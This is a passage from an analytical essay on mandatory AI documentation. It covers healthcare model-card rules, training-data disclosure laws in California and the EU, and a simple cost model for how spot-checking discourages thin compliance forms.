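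Writing was also not the only source of the burden. Developers told the agency that it was costly to support predictive tools using any item in a long standard list of patient data, which includes unlikely inputs such as the type of a patient's phone number. The agency proposed to shorten that list as well, which it could have done while keeping the cards.

The proposal also recommends dropping the criterion on reconciling medications, partly because the function is so widely used that developers would keep it anyway, and two criteria on security labels, partly because few products have them. Each argument makes sense by itself, but together they mean that a requirement can be a candidate for removal whether or not people use the result. The important question is what developers will do once they have a choice. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC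 expects them to have more time for the specific needs of the hospitals they serve. Those needs could include documentation if hospitals ask for it.

It should soon be clearer whether hospitals value the cards. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. If many hospitals do so, some of their staff must have valued the cards. If developers take the cards down and no purchasing committee complains, the agency's view will look much stronger. The result will be harder to interpret for small hospitals, which may want the information but lack the bargaining power to get it.

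The same post describes a different way for a government to learn about an AI system. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, is piloting AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Officials kept records of the vendors' performance, and a campaign group obtained some of them through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so more than half of the requests the AI had not approved were eventually approved. A vendor could not have put that figure on a form before launch, because it depends on how the system handled real cases. For some purposes, requiring vendors or officials to keep and share such records may be more useful than requiring a longer form.

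### Training data laws in California and Europe

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including how they acquired the data, how they cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early results broad and vague at best. OpenAI's disclosure says its data comes from publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and material from users and human labellers. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI used a particular novelist's books or their own personal information.

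Part of the problem is that the law requires a high-level summary, which a company can write while disclosing very little. Company lawyers have good reason to prefer this, given the copyright lawsuits against AI developers. xAI objects even to this requirement, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

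It is harder to say whether the law has improved matters. Orr cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index's finding that training data remains among the most opaque aspects of AI. But the index came out in December 2025, the month before the law took effect, so it is only a baseline. Most companies in it had earned no points for the properties of their data, so even a vague statement may be more than some of them had published. A fair test would be to ask the same companies the same questions a year later, and to check whether any copyright holder, customer or researcher had been able to use the answers.

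Orr's deeper objection is that a complete list of contents would still not explain why a company chose that data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run web crawlers, programs that collect pages for training, and outsiders don't know what determines which pages they fetch first. Research on crawlers suggests that this ordering can favour older, well-linked pages in English. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a messy series of decisions look orderly, which makes it harder to see where the company could have chosen differently.

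This is a good argument for asking about reasons, but not every reader needs them. The novelist mainly wants to know whether her books are in the dataset. A researcher studying why a model handles Welsh badly would find it more useful to know how the crawler works. A single summary is unlikely to meet both needs, especially if it is written to the minimum standard, in which case it may not help either reader.

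The European Union's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. It appears to require more than California's law, though much depends on what regulators accept as sufficient. The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules in August 2026, so companies have had only a few months to learn how strict it will be.

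The Act also calls for documentation of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, and this documentation is mainly for the regulator. Kawakami and colleagues point out that most responsible AI documents predate regulation and were designed for developers' needs, whereas regulators are now turning them into tools for compliance. Lawyers may then remove any admissions from a form that once helped a team think about its data. Winecoff and Bogen add that documents written for compliance may not give practical guidance to the people who deploy a system. A company that already has to write a long file for the regulator may be reluctant to write a second, more useful account for its customers.

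One advantage of official readers is that they can act on what they find. Kawakami and colleagues give the example of healthcare, where outside auditors use completed checklists to confirm that an institution meets the rules it must follow to stay open. The voluntary model cards on Hugging Face have no reader with that power.

### Checking the answers

The case for requirements is strongest where a developer would lose business by being the only one to disclose a weakness. If one vendor admits that its tool misses a third of sepsis cases and its rivals say nothing, the honest vendor may lose the sale to a worse product. A rule that makes everyone report the same figure removes that disadvantage. Vendors bound by HTI-1 were still competing with companies that could stay silent, which is why the complaint about uneven coverage matters. Chang and Custis found that organisations prioritised documentation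 only when a regulation or business requirement forced them to.

Compulsory documents can also be useful long after people first ignore them. A hospital investigating why an alert failed can compare what the developer promised with what the tool did. Nobody can write that record honestly after the failure. If the document was accurate, it doesn't matter much for this purpose that no doctor opened it in the previous year.

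However, it is much easier to check that a form is complete than to check that it is good. Reviewers of the GovAI forms mainly check for completeness, and more than half of the forms gave no performance results. Forms can also contain false answers. California's letter mentions a healthcare AI company that reached a settlement with the Texas attorney general over false claims about its products. A rule requiring forms would not have prevented this unless someone had checked the claims against the facts.

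The earlier example of the datasheet that cost its writer two hours overall shows how much checking a rule might need. Suppose the writer could instead produce a thin version in half an hour, which saves no time later. If the company requires a datasheet, the writer's expected cost of submitting the thin one is:

expected cost = time to write it + chance of rejection × cost of rejection

If the reviewer only checks that every box contains text, a thin datasheet is never rejected. It takes half an hour to write and a good one takes two hours, so the company gets a complete set of thin datasheets. Suppose instead that after a rejection the writer has to spend six hours rewriting the document and rearranging the launch. The two versions then take the same time on average when the thin one has a 25% chance of rejection (0.5 + 0.25 × 6 = 2). Above that, writing the good one first takes less time.

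A company with 200 datasheets could reach that level by having someone closely read a random sample of just over a quarter of them. At half an hour each, this would take about 26 hours, while writing all 200 properly would take 600. The six hours and the reading time are invented, but checking should usually take far less work than writing. The rules described here have mostly lacked such checks.

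The calculation depends on the reviewer being able to recognise a thin answer, which requires knowledge of the subject. It also depends on the writer being able to give a better one, which someone documenting a fine-tuned model can't always do. If reviewers reject every "unknown", inventing an answer becomes the easiest way to pass. Reviewers therefore have to accept gaps that the writer admits and explains, and send back vague answers that hide a gap.
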